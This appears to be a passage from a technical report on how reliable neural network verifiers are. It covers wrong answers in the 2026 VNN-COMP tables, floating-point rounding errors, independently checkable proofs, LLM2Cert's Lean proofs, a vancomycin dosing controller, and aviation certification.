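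Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each had a mode that reported proofs of all ten false properties planted in two networks. Both errors came from auto_LiRPA, the library they use to compute bounds. It treated pooling layers, which average small patches of an image, as if neighbouring patches never overlapped or left gaps, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed the fault. The 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs of 29 of 30 false properties on three other networks, and the exact cause is still unknown.

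VNN-COMP included versions of SoundnessBench in 2025 and 2026. Kaulen and colleagues state that every property in the 2025 version has a counterexample. Developers who know this can avoid mistakes by ensuring their tool never reports a proof. The 2026 version appears to mix true and false properties, since five tools each proved 14 of the 60. However, the organisers still relied on the competing tools to find the counterexamples. They plan to explore scoring against known answers.

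### Wrong answers in 2026

| Tool | Wrong answers | On cersyve | Where the others occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 6 | 16 other benchmarks, with 661 on sentence classification |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 0 | Sentence classification (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | 1 | Sentence classification (54), malware detection (2), aircraft collision avoidance (1) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 0 | SAT ReLU |
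| ACT | 10 | 0 | Shifted images (7), aircraft collision avoidance (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | 0 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | 0 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 0 | SoundnessBench |

These figures are for the main track, where Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright gave no wrong answers. SAT ReLU consists of 100 networks that encode logic problems with known answers. CORA and α,β-CROWN erred only on benchmarks designed to catch wrong answers, which suggests that ordinary benchmarks may miss some errors.

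The count combines false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. The difference matters for a safety certificate because a false proof can put an unsafe controller into service, while a false alarm may only require an engineer to do some retraining. Agate's faulty counterexamples probably account for most of its total. Nnenum's error on cersyve was probably a false alarm too, because the detailed results show a penalty on a property that three other tools proved.

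Cersyve contains only six false properties, too few to estimate reliably how often a verifier wrongly reports a proof. A verifier that reported proofs of 39 percent of false properties would still have a 5 percent chance of making no mistake on six of them.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Because of rounding, a property that holds for real numbers can fail in the running program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives the example of the activation function SoftSign(x) = x/(1 + |x|), which always rises with x in exact arithmetic but can fall in 32-bit arithmetic. At x = 15 the result is 0.9375, but at x = 15.00000286 it is about 0.93749994. The denominator should be 16.00000286, but 32-bit numbers near 16 are too widely spaced to represent that value, so it rounds up to 16.00000381, which makes the result too small.

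A rounding error affects a certificate as a very small disturbance would, so a margin such as the 0.2 in the running example easily covers it. In larger networks, rounding errors can build up over many operations, so engineers need a bound on the total.

An alternative is to verify the program itself. The study that gave the SoftSign example tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of C code with known correct answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct answers in 11 percent of cases, wrong answers in 3 percent and no answer in the rest, so roughly one in five of the answers they gave was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and supplying code for functions such as tanh made little difference.

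The study also found evidence in favour of common tests. Most of the tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark came out.

### Proofs that another program can check

Mature verifiers are so complex that verifying them directly would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). Checking a proof produced by a verifier is much simpler.

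For a ReLU network, such a proof can consist of cases and multipliers. In the forward invariance query for the two-sided controller, one case is x ≥ 0. A counterexample would need both x ≤ 1 and 0.8x > 1. Multiplying the first inequality by 0.8 gives 0.8x ≤ 0.8, which contradicts the second, so the proof of this case only needs to supply the multiplier 0.8. The case x < 0 works the same way. Finding the cases and multipliers can take hours for a large network, but checking them only requires simple arithmetic and confirming that the cases cover every input.

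*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that combines Marabou with a logic solver and writes proofs in a standard format. An independent program, Carcara, checked the proofs with exact arithmetic, and over 99 percent passed. The verifier gave one unsound answer, and the proof for that answer showed which steps might have caused the error.

Two parts of the process still require trust. PICID simplifies each query before the proof begins, and the proof does not cover that step. Carcara has no formal proof of correctness, although it is much smaller than PICID. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's own checker, which is older, uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can affect it too. Isac and colleagues know of only one formally verified checker for neural network proofs, and it works only for small networks.

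Proof size is another obstacle. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) removed unnecessary steps, making proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller. Checking the proofs took 30 to 88 percent less time, but verification took 7 to 20 percent longer. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes proving the property for a simpler network, then proving that this network covers everything the original can do. That work is still in progress.

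### Combining solvers with proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof with a small core called its kernel. LLM2Cert, by Cao and colleagues, uses the proof assistant Lean for conditions that SMT solvers cannot settle. A language model first proposes a certificate as an explicit formula, along with a controller if the system needs one. SMT solvers then have 30 seconds to prove each condition they can express. A language model writes a Lean proof for each remaining condition. It may revise the proof after an error but cannot change the statement being proved.

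One example is a two-variable system whose dynamics include a cosine. In this report's convention, the certificate is V(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1. SMT solvers proved three of the four conditions but not the fourth, which requires V to fall everywhere on the boundary. Z3 does not support cosines, dReal needs a bounded region, and a third solver ran out of time. The language model's third attempt in Lean proved that V falls at a rate of at least 0.3 on the whole boundary.

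LLM2Cert verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems, compared with about 63 when the language model had one attempt and no feedback. SMT solvers alone could not settle 22 of the 81, so Lean made a real difference. But the results depend partly on SMT solvers, because LLM2Cert accepts their "unsatisfiable" results without a proof. The certificates are short formulas, so the experiment does not show that Lean can handle a neural certificate with thousands of weights.

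Vancomycert does include a neural network. The network chooses a dose of vancomycin every 12 hours, and the concentration c in the blood must never exceed a limit C. In the patient model, each dose raises the concentration by at most p times its size. The safety condition is

c + p × (the dose chosen at c) ≤ C, for every c up to C.

If p is 0.02 and C is 20, for example, the network may give at most 400 units of the drug when c is 12. Sirman and colleagues used Marabou to check the condition for the network. They used the proof assistant Rocq to prove that any controller that meets the condition keeps the concentration within the limit after any number of doses, which is forward invariance for V(c) = c − C. Marabou therefore checks only a linear condition, while the Rocq proof handles the exponentials in the patient model and the unlimited number of doses.

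The Rocq proof uses Marabou's result as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof. The proof also assumes a patient model that treats the body as a single volume and requires each patient's absorption and elimination rates. The model covers doses taken by mouth, but hospitals usually give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections. The theorem doesn't establish that the treatment works, since a network that never gives any drug would satisfy it.

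### Comparing verifiers fairly

Shared file formats let every tool answer the same query, and VNN-COMP's organisers have published their evaluation platform. A company can therefore test a verifier under competition rules on its own server.

The scores also depend on how well developers tune their tools to each benchmark. The NNV team chose its methods separately for each benchmark, while the NeuralSAT team reports that its tool needs no tuning. An engineer with a new certificate has no settings prepared for it, so a tuned tool may perform worse on it than on the benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues list reduced tuning as one idea for future competitions.

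The competition version of a tool can also differ from the one engineers use. The α,β-CROWN team tells users to run its competition submission only to reproduce the competition results, and to use the main version for everything else.

### From benchmark tasks to real machines

The systems in the cersyve benchmark have two to six state variables, while a drone that can move and turn freely has 12: three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. If the boundary of a certified set passes through a million small boxes with six variables, it would pass through about 18 trillion with 12. The benchmark's networks are also small, and three tools already solve every instance, so a perfect score doesn't show how a tool would perform on a harder certificate.

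Cao and colleagues argue that researchers have chosen test systems to suit their solvers. They collected 233 entries from earlier work and removed duplicates, close variants and unsuitable cases, which left 80 distinct systems. Seven of the 29 entries with at least five state variables remained.

A problem with few inputs can still be realistic. The ACAS Xu benchmark consists of 45 networks that produce turning advice for aircraft to avoid collisions, and each network has five inputs. When researchers first verified them, some queries took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 queries with a limit of about two minutes per query. This is impressive progress, but the queries test the networks' advice, not the motion of the aircraft that follow it.

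Engineers can also find out whether a verifier can handle their certificate without a benchmark, by running it. They can't see whether a reported proof is correct, so it matters more whether a verifier that is sound on the benchmark is also sound on their certificate. A verifier that falsely proves a property in cersyve is clearly unsuitable, so the benchmark is useful as a minimum test. Passing is much weaker evidence, because new types of layer or dynamics can expose new bugs, as the pooling layers did. Engineers could test for such bugs by planting hidden counterexamples in networks similar to their own.

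### What certifiers can use

The aviation company Collins Aerospace contributed a VNN-COMP benchmark with networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last. Some of its 62 queries test whether small changes in the sensor readings can alter the prediction too much. Seven tools answered all of the queries in 2026. In its description of the benchmark, the company says certification authorities will require high-assurance verification before they approve machine learning for safety-critical functions.

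The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace examined this approach in an April 2023 joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). Learning assurance is EASA's term for evidence that developers trained a model properly and that it behaves as required. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable and robust, which formal methods can help show. In November 2025, the agency proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

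A benchmark score alone cannot justify deployment, because it concerns other people's networks. A certifier needs a proof about the applicant's own safety certificate and closed-loop system, and reasons to trust the exact version of the verifier that produced it. Benchmark results can supply some of those reasons, especially if the tests include false properties that are hard to refute. A proof checked by an independent program is better evidence, because the certifier can then focus on the checker, the unproved steps and whether the query accurately describes the aircraft.
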